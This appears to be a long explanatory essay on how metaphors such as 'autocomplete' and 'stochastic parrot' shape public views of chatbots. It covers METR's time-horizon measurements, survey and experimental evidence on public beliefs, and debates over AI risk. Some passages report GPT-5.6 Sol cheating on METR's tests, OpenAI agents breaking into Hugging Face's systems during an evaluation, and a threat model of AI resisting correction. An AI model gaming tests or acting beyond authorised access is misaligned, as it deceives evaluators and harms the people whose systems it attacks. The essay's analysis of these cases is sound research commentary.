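METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, introduced the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's horizon is the task length at which it succeeds on half of tasks, measured by how long they take a person. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the model's success rate on tasks of different lengths and finds where the curve crosses 50%. If a model completes three quarters of one-hour tasks and one quarter of four-hour tasks, its horizon is two hours.

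METR's estimates rose from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. But Timothy B. Lee (2026) pointed out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the test, so few tasks remained that could show the limit of its ability. Only five of the 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more.

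Cheating made the next estimate even harder to interpret. METR (2026) reported in June that GPT-5.6 Sol exploited flaws in the test or used forbidden strategies more often than any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic harness. The model's estimated time horizon was either 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted these attempts, and METR considered neither figure reliable (The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*). OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post.

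METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in its 20 November update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that required judgment. METR's staff thought none of the evaluations designed by the models were useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

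### Next tokens, trained tests and uneven results

Astra still produces every proof and every game move one token at a time, as critics can point out. But this description is less complete for an agent than for a chatbot, because an agent's results depend on its tools and harness as well as on the model's predictions.

The objection that developers can train for benchmarks is more serious. Reward training needs tasks that a program can check, and most benchmarks consist of such tasks, so models improve fastest on the work that is easiest to test. Witkin adds in *Against the METR graph* that METR's original tasks rarely involved scarce resources or mistakes with serious consequences, and never involved working with other agents. These are good reasons not to treat a time horizon as a forecast of what an AI system can do in an office, but they give no reason to discount a verified proof of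 an open problem.

Data from inside AI companies suggest that models can complete much longer tasks on benchmarks than in ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a November 2026 essay, Ramez Naam used figures from Google and OpenAI to estimate the length of real tasks that their models complete 80% of the time. He got about nine minutes for Google and 16 for OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upward to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmarks were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

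Some of this difference comes from how people measure task length. METR timed generally skilled programmers, while an expert who already knows the code may finish the same task up to ten times faster. Even after a tenfold correction, a difference of three or four times would remain.

Performance also varies between fields. On Epoch's index of capabilities, Astra has the highest score in mathematics but trails Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering (Jaeho Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced a benchmark covering fields such as chip design, law and finance. The best model scored 12%, partly because the benchmark was designed to be hard for current models.

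In another METR experiment, six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model that volunteers had already optimized heavily. With budgets of up to $10,000 per run, GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5% (The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*). METR estimated, with great uncertainty, that each 1% improvement costs people about $2,500. At that rate, $10,000 of human work would yield about 4%.

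OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all released new flagship models in November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), so some of these weaknesses may already be smaller. But newer models do not improve evenly. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz found GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent than its predecessors but worse in many practical respects, though this is one user's judgment. Neither an image of a generally incapable machine nor a single score for general ability captures this mix of successes and failures.

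### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack.

None of the four images would have led anyone to expect this. Autocomplete, the parrot and the blurry JPEG describe systems that can do nothing worse than produce bad text. Someone could extend the parrot image to cover the break-in, since the web contains many accounts of hacking and an agent that imitates them can do damage. But the imitation does damage only if a harness carries out the agent's commands, and the parrot image doesn't include a harness. The bullshitter is a little closer because he disregards a rule that other speakers follow,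 but he does so to impress an audience.

Reward training gives a better reason to expect trouble, because a program that checks only the result will reward a forbidden method as readily as a permitted one if both pass. METR had reported GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating a few weeks before the break-in. That report doesn't prove that reward training caused the break-in, but it would have been a more useful warning than any of the images.

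Gebru and Bender argue that the summer's hacking incidents were security failures, and that talk of "runaway" models shifts responsibility from companies to their products. They are right that OpenAI was responsible for containing its agents. But agents that could only produce plausible text would not have needed such strong containment.

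## What surveys and experiments show about public beliefs

People who call a chatbot autocomplete or a parrot usually want to correct an exaggerated idea of it. They assume that the public overrates chatbots and that a deflationary description will make people trust them less. Surveys partly support the first assumption. Experiments have so far given little support to the second, and in one, people trusted a chatbot more when researchers described it as more like a machine.

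### Looking things up or predicting words

In August 2025, the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research asked 2,301 American adults what a chatbot is doing when it answers a question. The education researcher Punya Mishra analysed their data in *How do people think AI works?* (2026). Only 28% chose the answer closest to the autocomplete metaphor, which was that the chatbot guesses the next words from patterns it has learned. The largest share, 45%, thought it looks up the exact answer in a database. Another 21% thought it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% that a person in the background writes each reply.

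Regular users did no better, with 27% choosing prediction and 44% choosing the database, the same result within the survey's margin of error. This is unsurprising because users see only fluent answers that are usually right, which either method could produce. People knew somewhat more about training, and 39% correctly said that the system had read huge amounts of text. Another 33% thought programmers had written rules for it, and 23% thought people had typed in answers to millions of questions.

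Believing in the database makes people overrate chatbots in one way and underrate them in another. Someone who holds this belief will trust an invented date too much, because a database contains only what somebody put into it. The same person should also expect a chatbot to fail at anything nobody has written down before, such as a translation into a newly invented language. The autocomplete image corrects the first mistake. The parrot image, if people take it to mean repetition, reinforces the second. (The 45% were not entirely wrong, since many chatbots now search the web.)

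Mishra also reports that only 51% of people understood that AI systems make things up. But the question was about the meaning of the word "hallucination", and people who have seen chatbots make errors may not know the term. The wrong answers are still useful, because 21% thought the word means that the AI creates images in its mind, which is close to the misreading that Hicks, Humphries and Slater warned about.

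### Twelve thousand metaphors for AI

Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, asked Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like ..." and give a reason. Unlike a multiple-choice survey, this can show which comparisons people come up with themselves. The researchers recruited about 1,000 people a month between May 2023 and August 2024, with a few months missing, and kept nearly 11,800 answers. A program grouped the answers by similarity of meaning, and the researchers merged the groups by hand into 20 dominant metaphors.

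The most common metaphors were a tool and a brain, at 10% each, followed by a search engine (9%), an assistant (8%), a robot (8%) and a computer (7%). The list also included libraries, genies, children, teachers and gods, but none of the four deflationary metaphors. The closest was the mirror, at 4%, which included comparisons with a distorted mirror and an echo chamber. Individual participants did have similar ideas. One described AI as a computer that predicts the next word with no understanding. Another compared it to a copy machine that tries to replicate information, and a third to an uncle who has a lot to say and is right half the time, which is close to the bullshitter.

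The metaphors became more human-like over the period. A larger share compared AI to a teacher, a friend or an assistant, and a smaller share to a computer, a search engine or a mirror. Cheng and colleagues counted a metaphor as human-like if a language model estimated that "he" or "she" was more probable than "it" in place of "AI" in the sentence. "AI is a teacher" counts, for example, because "he" fits better than "it". The share of human-like metaphors rose by 34%. The researchers also scored metaphors for warmth and competence by comparing them with lists of words that suggest each quality. Warmth rose by 41%, while competence fell by 8%.

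These scores are crude for individual answers. For example, a comparison with a next-word predictor that understands nothing was scored as warm, and a comparison with a "forever friend" was scored as cold. Averages over thousands of answers are more reliable, and the trend toward human-like comparisons also appears in the counts of teachers and friends. So the public's own metaphors became more human-like while critics were popularizing deflationary ones. However, the question was about AI in general, and some people had something other than a chatbot in mind. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that by February 2026, chatbots were the most common first association Americans had with AI, though about one in ten still thought of robots and science fiction.

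People's metaphors were also weakly correlated with their trust in AI. Those who compared AI to a god or a brain tended to trust it more, and those who compared it to a thief tended to trust it less. Age, gender, race, time and use of AI tools explained 12% of the variation in trust. Adding the 20 metaphors explained another 3 percentage points, and adding the scores for warmth, competence and human-likeness explained another 6. These correlations don't show that a metaphor changes anyone's trust, because a person who already thinks AI companies steal from artists will tend to compare AI to a thief. Researchers have to assign descriptions at random to measure their effects.

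### Videos about machines, tools and companions

In November 2024, Chen, Kim and colleagues randomly assigned 470 American adults without specialist knowledge to watch one of three videos or no video (*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, 2026). The videos were under five minutes long and had the same narrator, introduction and explanation of how language models learn from data. Their middle sections differed, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett's three ways of explaining a complex system. The machine video explained the mechanism that generates text, the tool video explained what the models are useful for, and the companion video explained how they might be social partners with intentions of their own.

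Participants then rated how far language models possess each of 40 mental capacities, from remembering things to feeling tired, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average rating was 2.76 after the companion video and 2.40 in the other three groups combined. The companion video raised ratings of both cognitive capacities, such as reasoning (5.00 against 4.47), and emotional ones (2.15 against 1.62). The machine video, the closest to the autocomplete metaphor, did not reliably lower either set of ratings.

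Participants already gave emotional capacities very low ratings, so the machine video could hardly have lowered them further. But they rated cognitive capacities above the middle of the scale, so the video could have lowered those ratings considerably. Perhaps most of them already thought of a language model as a machine and saw no conflict between being a machine and knowing things. The study could also have missed small effects, since Chen and colleagues chose the minimum group size to detect a difference of half a standard deviation.

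Average trust in the models' outputs was highest after the tool video (4.77) and lowest after the companion video (4.31), with the machine and no-video groups in between. This contradicts the idea that a more human-like description makes people trust a system more. The machine video's explanation of the mechanism apparently made the technology more approachable. People who had watched it felt warmer towards language models than those who had watched nothing (4.98 against 4.48) and were more confident that they could get a model to do what they wanted (5.15 against 4.70).

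The trust people report may differ from how they behave. In August 2025, Chen and colleagues showed the same videos to 604 new participants and had them answer eight difficult factual questions with help from a fictitious language model called Theta. One question was whether food takes 7 or 30 seconds to reach the stomach. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half, some right and some wrong, contradicted themselves. For example, one answer said that divers can visit the sunken city of Port Royal, then said that the authorities have banned diving there. The researchers counted how often participants gave the same answer as Theta.

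The videos made no reliable difference overall. Participants agreed with Theta 75.1% of the time after the machine video, 75.8% after no video, 74.4% after the tool video and 76.6% after the companion video. The machine video did affect how people treated contradictory answers:

| | Agreed with consistent answers | Agreed with contradictory answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All participants | 85.2% | 62.3% | 22.9 points |
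| Machine video | 87.3% | 57.1% | 30.2 points |

People who had watched the machine video accepted Theta's consistent answers at least as often as everyone else and rejected its contradictory ones more often. This is better than a general loss of trust, because readers who doubt every answer equally don't benefit from the good ones.

Participants agreed with about 80% of Theta's false answers and 71% of its true ones, perhaps because some of the correct answers run against common beliefs. The researchers had chosen questions whose answers people were unlikely to know. The study gives no evidence that the machine video helped people with false answers that are fluent and consistent, which are the kind the bullshitter image warns about. Real chatbots also contradict themselves much less often than Theta did, so the video may help less in ordinary use.

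Using Theta also changed some people's beliefs. In the companion group, people who rated cognitive capacities after answering the questions gave lower ratings than people who rated them before (5.41 against 5.83). The tool group showed a similar difference (4.79 against 5.33). The difference wasn't reliable across all the groups together, but in these two it was about as large as the effect of the companion video. Seeing a model make mistakes for a few minutes may lower expectations more than an explanation of how it works.

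### Changing the words and keeping the facts

The videos differed in content as well as language. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tried to vary only the language. They took published articles about language models and about recommendation systems, such as the software that suggests films on Netflix, and edited each into a plain version and an anthropomorphic one, which described the system as if it were human. In the anthropomorphic version, for example, nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while in the plain version nobody understands the mechanisms behind them.

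Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages in one of the versions. The analysis included 815 people who had passed a reading test. The questions covered who is to blame when AI causes harm, whether people might lose control of it, whether it will replace doctors and teachers, whether safety tests work, and whether its effect on society is good or bad.

Hou and colleagues compared the two versions with Bayes factors. A Bayes factor of 10 in favour of an effect means that the data are ten times as probable if the wording matters as if it doesn't. Bayes factors can also favour no effect, whereas an ordinary significance test can't distinguish evidence of no effect from a lack of evidence either way. When the researchers analysed the two technologies together, the data favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 measures and were inconclusive on the other. For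 language models alone, the data favoured no effect on seven measures, were inconclusive on five, and gave weak evidence of an effect on one, which asked whether AI will match human teachers.

A separate group of 97 people read articles about catastrophic dangers from AI, one of which compared AI's potential power to that of nuclear weapons. Afterward, they had a much worse opinion of AI's effect on society (Bayes factor of about 147,000) and less confidence in safety testing (Bayes factor of about 37). Reading can therefore change people's opinions within a single session, so stubbornness or inattention alone doesn't explain the lack of effect from wording.

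The test of the danger articles is less rigorous than the test of wording because it had no control group, so the researchers could only compare readers' answers before and after reading. They also asked different questions about safety testing before and after, always in the same order, which could explain some of the change in those answers. The question about society was the same both times, so that result is more secure. The evidence favoured no change on three of the 13 measures, including the combined measure of whether AI will replace human work, and was inconclusive on eight.

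In an earlier test of the same idea, in 2024, Nanna Inie, Stefania Druga, Peter Zukerman and Emily Bender gave people descriptions of fictitious AI products in either human-like or plain language. According to Hou and colleagues, the human-like wording did not affect trust overall, though there were signs that the effect depends on the product and the wording. The paper's title proposes replacing "AI" with "probabilistic automation". That term may be more accurate, but this experiment doesn't show that it would make people more cautious.

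An effect on blame is more likely, because grammar influences blame in other settings. In an experiment by Caitlin Fausey and Lera Boroditsky, people who read that Mrs. Smith "toppled the candle" and set a tablecloth on fire blamed her more than people who read that "the candle toppled". *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (2025) applied this to a story about "Dr. A.I.", a language model whose advice for treating a cold puts several people in hospital and kills one. In the agent version, Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended" the cure. In the instrument version, the company created the model, and a recommendation "was generated by Dr A.I."

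The 122 students rated the AI's responsibility almost the same on average whichever version they read, at 49.9 and 49.1 on a scale from 1 to 100. A difference appeared only when the researchers took experience with AI into account. Students with little experience held the AI more responsible if they read the version whose grammar made it the agent, while those with more experience did not. The researchers think people who lack their own idea of how AI works adopt the one the grammar suggests.

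The explanation is plausible and has some support from studies of robots. Factory workers found a robot more human-like when its description called it Paul and said that it "waits patiently", but a later study with technology students did not find this effect. The evidence that wording shifts blame is weak. *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* also concludes that the agent version reduced the company's share of the blame, but the company's average blame rating was slightly higher in that version (72 against 69). The conclusion depends on a statistical model in which the effect of wording varies with experience, and most students in the sample reported hardly any experience.

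### When "machine" is a compliment

In some contexts, people trust something more because it is like a machine. They expect a calculator to be more accurate than a person, for example. Communication researchers use the term "machine heuristic" for the general expectation that machines are precise and impartial. Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger (2026), in *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication*, found that this expectation can work in a chatbot's favour. They gave 862 people in Germany a news article about a study in which a chatbot answered patients' questions better than doctors did. One version of the article emphasized progress and the other emphasized risks. The description of the chatbot stressed its warmth and empathy, or its precision and objectivity, or neither.

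The table shows how average trust, on a 7-point scale, differed from trust in the risk article with a neutral description. The figures are sums of coefficients from the researchers' statistical model and apply to a reader with average knowledge and experience of AI.

| Description of the chatbot | Risk article | Progress article |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0 | +0.43 |
| Human-like | +0.28 | +0.31 |
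| Machine-like | +0.48 | +0.43 |

Machine-like wording raised trust by about half a point when the article was about risks. It made no difference in the progress article, where trust was 0.43 higher with or without it. Perhaps readers of the risk article wanted reassurance and got it from words like "precise" and "objective", while readers of the progress article were already reassured.

This experiment shows that "it's only a machine" can backfire. It doesn't show that deflationary descriptions raise trust, because "precise and objective" is a flattering description that wouldn't fit a parrot. But a listener who thinks that machines look up exact answers may take "only a machine" as a promise of accuracy, and in the Searchlight survey nearly half the public thought chatbots worked that way. In the University of South Carolina's *AI Global Public Opinion Tracker* (2025), nearly half of Americans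 also preferred AI that solves technical problems efficiently to AI that imitates human conversation and empathy.

The advantage disappeared when people talked to a chatbot themselves. In a second experiment, Silva Luna and colleagues had 868 people learn about brain–computer interfaces from one of two chatbots. "Kai" had a human face and a warm style, while "InfoBot" had a picture of a chip and a terse style. Participants felt a stronger personal connection with Kai but trusted the two about equally.

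A chatbot's behavior may affect trust much more than the way it is described. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which a chatbot was instructed to behave with more or less warmth and competence, while its description stayed the same. Trust was 2.3 points higher on a 7-point scale when the chatbot was at its most competent than at its least, and 0.6 points higher at its warmest than at its coldest. These figures aren't directly comparable with the German ones, partly because each participant met many versions of the chatbot and could compare them. They do suggest that a description has limited influence on people who can judge the answers for themselves. Users often can't do this, particularly when they ask about something they don't know.

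### Beasts, viruses and the power of metaphor

People who worry about metaphors for AI often cite a 2011 study of crime by Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky. Participants read a report about rising crime in a fictional city. Some versions called crime a beast preying on the city and others a virus infecting it, but the statistics were the same. According to Cheng and colleagues, people who read about a virus were more inclined to support rehabilitation, and those who read about a beast to support punishment. If one word can influence opinions about crime, "parrot" might influence opinions about AI.

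Follow-up experiments on this finding have had mixed results. In 2014, Gerard Steen and colleagues ran four experiments that added a version with no metaphor, and found that the metaphors had no effect. Reading about crime made people more favourable to law enforcement whichever version they read. Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in 2015 with new experiments in which the metaphors did have an effect, and argued that public opinion on crime had changed since their original study.

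Steen and colleagues' result resembles the findings on AI, where articles about danger changed opinions but anthropomorphic wording mostly did not. In both cases, readers seem to have responded mainly to the subject matter. A 2002 meta-analysis of persuasion experiments by Pradeep Sopory and James Dillard also found that metaphorical messages changed attitudes only slightly more than literal ones. The correlation was about 0.07, so the use of metaphor explained about half a percent of the variation in attitudes.

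A small effect could still matter for a phrase that millions of people hear for years, and none of the AI experiments measured more than the immediate effect of a single session. "Beast" and "virus" also differ from the deflationary images because they suggest what to do about crime without making any claim that a reader could check. "It's just autocomplete" suggests that the system will fail at certain tasks, which a person can test by trying them.

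### An experiment on the four images

None of the experiments described here randomly assigned people to read that a chatbot is a parrot, autocomplete, a blurry JPEG or a bullshitter, so they provide no direct evidence on whether these metaphors lower trust. The machine video came closest, but it explained a mechanism and didn't tell viewers what a language model can't do. An experiment that tested the four metaphors directly would not be difficult to run.

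Each participant would read one paragraph. Each metaphor for chatbots would come in two versions, one that only makes the comparison ("a chatbot works like autocomplete") and one that adds the dismissive conclusion ("it is only autocomplete, so it can't reason"). A ninth group would read a literal description of next-token prediction, and a tenth would read about something unrelated. Without the literal description, researchers couldn't tell whether an effect came from the metaphor or from the information about how chatbots work. Steen and colleagues' version without a metaphor served the same purpose.

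An experiment should measure more than trust, because lower trust is an improvement only where trust was too high. Participants could instead estimate how often a particular chatbot succeeds at various tasks, and researchers could compare the estimates with its actual success rates. Suppose it summarizes a document correctly 90% of the time and quotes obscure books correctly 30% of the time. The error in the last column is the average squared difference between the estimates and these rates.

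| What a participant expects | Summaries | Obscure quotations | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reading | 60% | 60% | 0.09 |
| After becoming more sceptical about everything | 50% | 50% | 0.10 |
| After learning where the chatbot is weak | 80% | 40% | 0.01 |

The general sceptic trusts the chatbot less than before and understands its abilities slightly less well. The participant in the last row trusts it as much as before on average, but understands its abilities much better. Researchers who asked only a single question about trust would count the first change as a success for the deflationary description and miss the second.

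The tasks should also match what each metaphor implies. The blurry JPEG should make people doubt exact quotations from obscure books more than summaries of a document in the prompt. Autocomplete should make them doubt a decoded message more when the message is an unlikely string of words. If people take the parrot to mean repetition, it should make them expect a model to fail at following newly invented rules, which would mislead them about a model that can. The effect of the bullshitter metaphor is best measured through behaviour. Researchers could show participants confident answers, some of them false, and let them pay a few cents from their fee to check each one.

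The main cost is the number of participants. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation between two groups, with the usual threshold for statistical significance, researchers need about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.2² = 392

people in each group, or nearly 4,000 for all ten. That is several times the size of any of the experiments on wording, but only a third of the number of people who supplied metaphors to Cheng and colleagues. Asking the same participants again a month later would show whether the images stick. Researchers would also have to measure the chatbot's success rates again for each new model, because an image that improved people's estimates in 2023 could make them worse in 2026.

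## From descriptions to judgments of risk and policy

People who agree that a chatbot is only autocomplete can still disagree about what a government should do about it. Some critics of the deflationary metaphors fear that these make a dangerous technology look harmless. Many people who use the metaphors think exaggeration is more dangerous, because it lets companies avoid blame and draws attention away from harm already happening.

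### The complacency argument and the hype argument

The argument that deflationary images breed complacency runs as follows:

1. Deflationary images persuade people that language models don't understand anything.
2. People who believe this conclude that the models can't be very dangerous.
3. Language models are very dangerous, or may soon be.
4. Therefore, deflationary images make people underestimate a serious danger.

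Grzankowski and colleagues write that if everyone were convinced that language models only predict tokens, it would be hard to see why the models might pose an existential threat. LPE Project's *The Real AI Threat Is the Bubble, Not the Apocalypse* makes this kind of argument. It calls language models "bullshit machines" that understand nothing about the world, and gives this as a reason to doubt that advanced AI will cause mass job losses or other catastrophes.

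The opposing argument is about hype:

1. Companies describe their products as powerful minds.
2. People who accept this description blame the product instead of the company, and worry about imaginary future machines instead of present harms.
3. Deflationary images present the product as an ordinary machine that a company built and sells.
4. Therefore, deflationary images help people hold companies responsible and notice present harms.

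Bender and Hanna make this case at book length in *The AI Con* (2025). They begin with a forum in late 2023 at which Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, asked everyone for their "p(doom)", the probability that AI will destroy humanity. The answers ranged from 0 to 90%. Bender and Hanna call such talk a "ruse" that keeps people in awe of the technology and too distracted to see what it is doing to them. Speaking to the BBC in May 2026, Bender similarly described companies' warnings about their own products as "unsubstantiated claims of power" (UW Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026)).

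The point about responsibility is the stronger part of the hype argument. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) discusses *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which the airline's chatbot had given a customer false information. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot could be responsible for it and held the airline liable, without needing to decide whether the chatbot understood anything. Exaggeration can also do direct harm when officials cut staff because they believe a chatbot can replace them. A critical review of *The AI Con* in The Philosophical Salon describes the book's analysis of public services as perhaps its strongest section.

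Both arguments rely on the step from "does not understand" to "not dangerous". The complacency argument requires only that people take this step, even if the reasoning is bad, whereas the hype argument works only if the reasoning is good, at least for catastrophes. Otherwise, the scenarios dismissed as imaginary might be real possibilities.

### Harm without understanding

Examples in *The AI Con* show that a system doesn't need to understand anything to do harm. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his young daughters because software had matched his driver's licence photo to a video of a thief. In February 2023, they held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for eleven hours after another false match. Nobody thinks that face-matching software understands theft, but it did harm because the police trusted its matches.

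Bender and Hanna would readily agree that a system without understanding can get someone arrested, since this is their point about present harms. But then a lack of understanding doesn't rule out greater harm either. How much harm a system can do depends on its abilities and on what people let it control.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes two main routes to catastrophe, and neither depends on understanding in Bender's sense. One is accident or misuse. In 2022, Fabio Urbina and colleagues showed that a program for designing medicines could easily be adapted to design poisons. It produced thousands of candidate chemical weapons, some potentially deadlier than any known, without any understanding of what a poison is. The other is a system that pursues goals in conflict with human interests and resists correction. Such a system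 would have to plan well and acquire resources, but it wouldn't need communicative intent or an inner life. The computer scientist Stuart Russell made this point in *Human Compatible* (2019), arguing that a machine's competence matters rather than its consciousness.

A better argument for reassurance would name an ability:

1. A certain kind of harm requires a certain ability.
2. The system lacks that ability.
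3. Therefore, the system can't cause that kind of harm.

This argument is valid, and evidence can support or refute its second premise. A chatbot needs only to write plausible text to invent a court case that a careless lawyer will cite. But a system has to find and exploit a weakness to break into a company's servers, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. The claim that a system doesn't understand is relevant here only if it correctly predicts that the system can't find and exploit such a weakness.

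### Who believes what

The table sorts several prominent people by whether they think language models understand anything and whether they mainly warn about AI or mainly reassure.

| | Mainly warn of serious dangers | Mainly think the dangers exaggerated |
|---|---|---|
| Models understand, at least in part | Geoffrey Hinton | Andrew Ng |
| Models do not understand | Bender and Hanna; Gary Marcus; Narayanan and Kapoor | Yann LeCun |

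Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Like Williamson, he thinks good prediction requires understanding. Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research group, also thinks language models understand the world to some extent, but he considers fears of extinction far-fetched. LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks language models lack any real grasp of the physical world and has dismissed the existential threat as nonsense.

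Marcus, a psychologist and longtime critic of language models, wrote in 2023 that he was worried about mediocre AI, meaning unreliable systems that people use everywhere. In a more recent essay, *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he argues that people who warned that human-level AI was imminent wanted to slow its development but sped it up instead, because they accepted too much of the industry's hype. If he is right, a deflationary description can make AI safer by making the race to build it less urgent, which counters the argument that such descriptions make people complacent.

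Narayanan and Kapoor are harder to place. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change how people live and work. They take accidents and misuse seriously but consider catastrophic misalignment, in which a system acts against its makers' intentions, much more speculative. Most of their remedies lie outside the model. For instance, a model asked for a persuasive email can't distinguish a marketer from a fraudster, so they would rather strengthen recipients' defences. These arguments don't depend on what a model understands, and Narayanan and Kapoor are in the bottom row mainly because of their earlier essay on ChatGPT as a bullshit generator.

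There are people in all four cells, so whether someone thinks language models understand is a poor guide to whether they think the models are dangerous. Which column a person belongs in also depends on what "danger" means. If it meant only human extinction, Bender, Hanna, Narayanan and Kapoor would all move to the right-hand column with no change in their views.

### Which harms the images reveal

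Each metaphor draws attention to some harms and away from others. The entries in this table are judgments about what a person would expect from a system that worked as the metaphor suggests.

| Harm | Autocomplete | Parrot | Blurry JPEG | Bullshitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Copying | Partly | Yes | Partly | No |
| Bias | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Misuse | No | No | No | Partly |
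| Unauthorized action by agents | No | No | No | No |

All four images warn of false answers. A parrot may also repeat someone else's words exactly, a risk the blurry JPEG obscures by suggesting that a model keeps only approximations. The parrot brings bias to mind too, because a system that repeats what it has heard will repeat insults and stereotypes. In a 2023 Scientific American article, Bender and Hanna described synthetic text as a pollutant that reflects and amplifies the bigotry in its training data. The JPEG is more ambiguous about bias because it treats a model as a record of human culture, which may suggest that any bias comes from society and not from a developer's choices.

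The parrot, autocomplete and blurry JPEG metaphors make misuse harder to see because they make the model seem too weak to help a criminal. The bullshitter is a partial exception, since the indifference to truth that is a defect when a patient asks about a drug is useful to a propagandist. *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us* discusses how text that commits nobody to any truth can serve fascist propaganda. Still, none of the four metaphors would make anyone think of chemical weapons or the break-in at Hugging Face. They are better guides to the harm a model does by getting things wrong than to the harm it does by succeeding at something it shouldn't do.

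*Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us* also objects to the hype argument itself. It regards AI as a series of political projects and says that removing all the hype would solve hardly any problems. For example, an employer may replace skilled workers with a chatbot that everyone knows is worse, just because it is cheaper. This employer has no false belief about the chatbot for a deflationary description to correct.

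### Does talk of catastrophe distract people?

Supporters of the hype argument often claim that warnings about catastrophe distract from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct this as an argument with two premises. The first is that discussing existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the policy debate, lets companies steer that debate toward future risks, and leads politicians to focus legislation on future systems. The second is that if discussing existential risk has these effects, it distracts from present harms.

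Swoboda and colleagues doubt that the first effect is real. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold after 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the fear. Extra investment could also pay for work on present problems. One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risk, but the objection is sound regardless. It also applies to Marcus, who would have to show that the race to build AI sped up because of the warnings rather than because the products sold well.

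Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the effect on individuals. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. Some participants read five headlines, each with an opening passage, about catastrophic risks from AI. Others read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. All then rated various outcomes.

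The catastrophic headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. In the first experiment they also raised concern about AI's capability to cause present harms, by 0.18 points. In the third and largest experiment, participants thought present harms were more likely than catastrophes, regardless of what they had read.

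One result does suggest distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read the catastrophic headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of hypotheses tested (p = 0.051). In the third experiment, the same rating was 0.11 points higher than in the control group. The reported p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to 0.4, so a large distraction effect is unlikely but a small one remains possible.

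*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a LessWrong post, welcomes the result and argues that claims of one worry displacing another are usually false. Extinction warnings may also move the public too little to distract it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people for *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, a study partly by an advocacy foundation. They argue that such warnings have not produced lasting public engagement, while nearer dangers such as job losses and damage to mental health do raise concern.

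A survey can't show whether the warnings distract institutions. Participants can rate every risk as high without having to choose between them, but a parliament that spends a month on extinction has a month less for facial recognition. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction. It treats the Zurich experiments as evidence that the warnings don't distract individuals, but leaves open whether they divert funding and regulatory attention. Researchers could study this by comparing how many hearings and how much money governments devote to present harms before and after a surge of warnings.

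Some legislators already accept the distraction argument. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Britain's House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, such as cyberattacks and terrorist content. The Lords still thought catastrophic risks could not be ruled out.

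Senator Bernie Sanders is a small counterexample. In a December 2025 *Guardian* article, quoted by Muldowney (2025) in *Bernie Sanders Falls for Mathy-Maths and Doomer Gloom*, he warned of existential dangers but also raised AI's effects on the economy, the environment and child-rearing. He then hosted a panel called "The Existential Threat of AI", which Bender and Hanna (2026) criticized on their podcast in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*.

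### Forecasters who may expect too little

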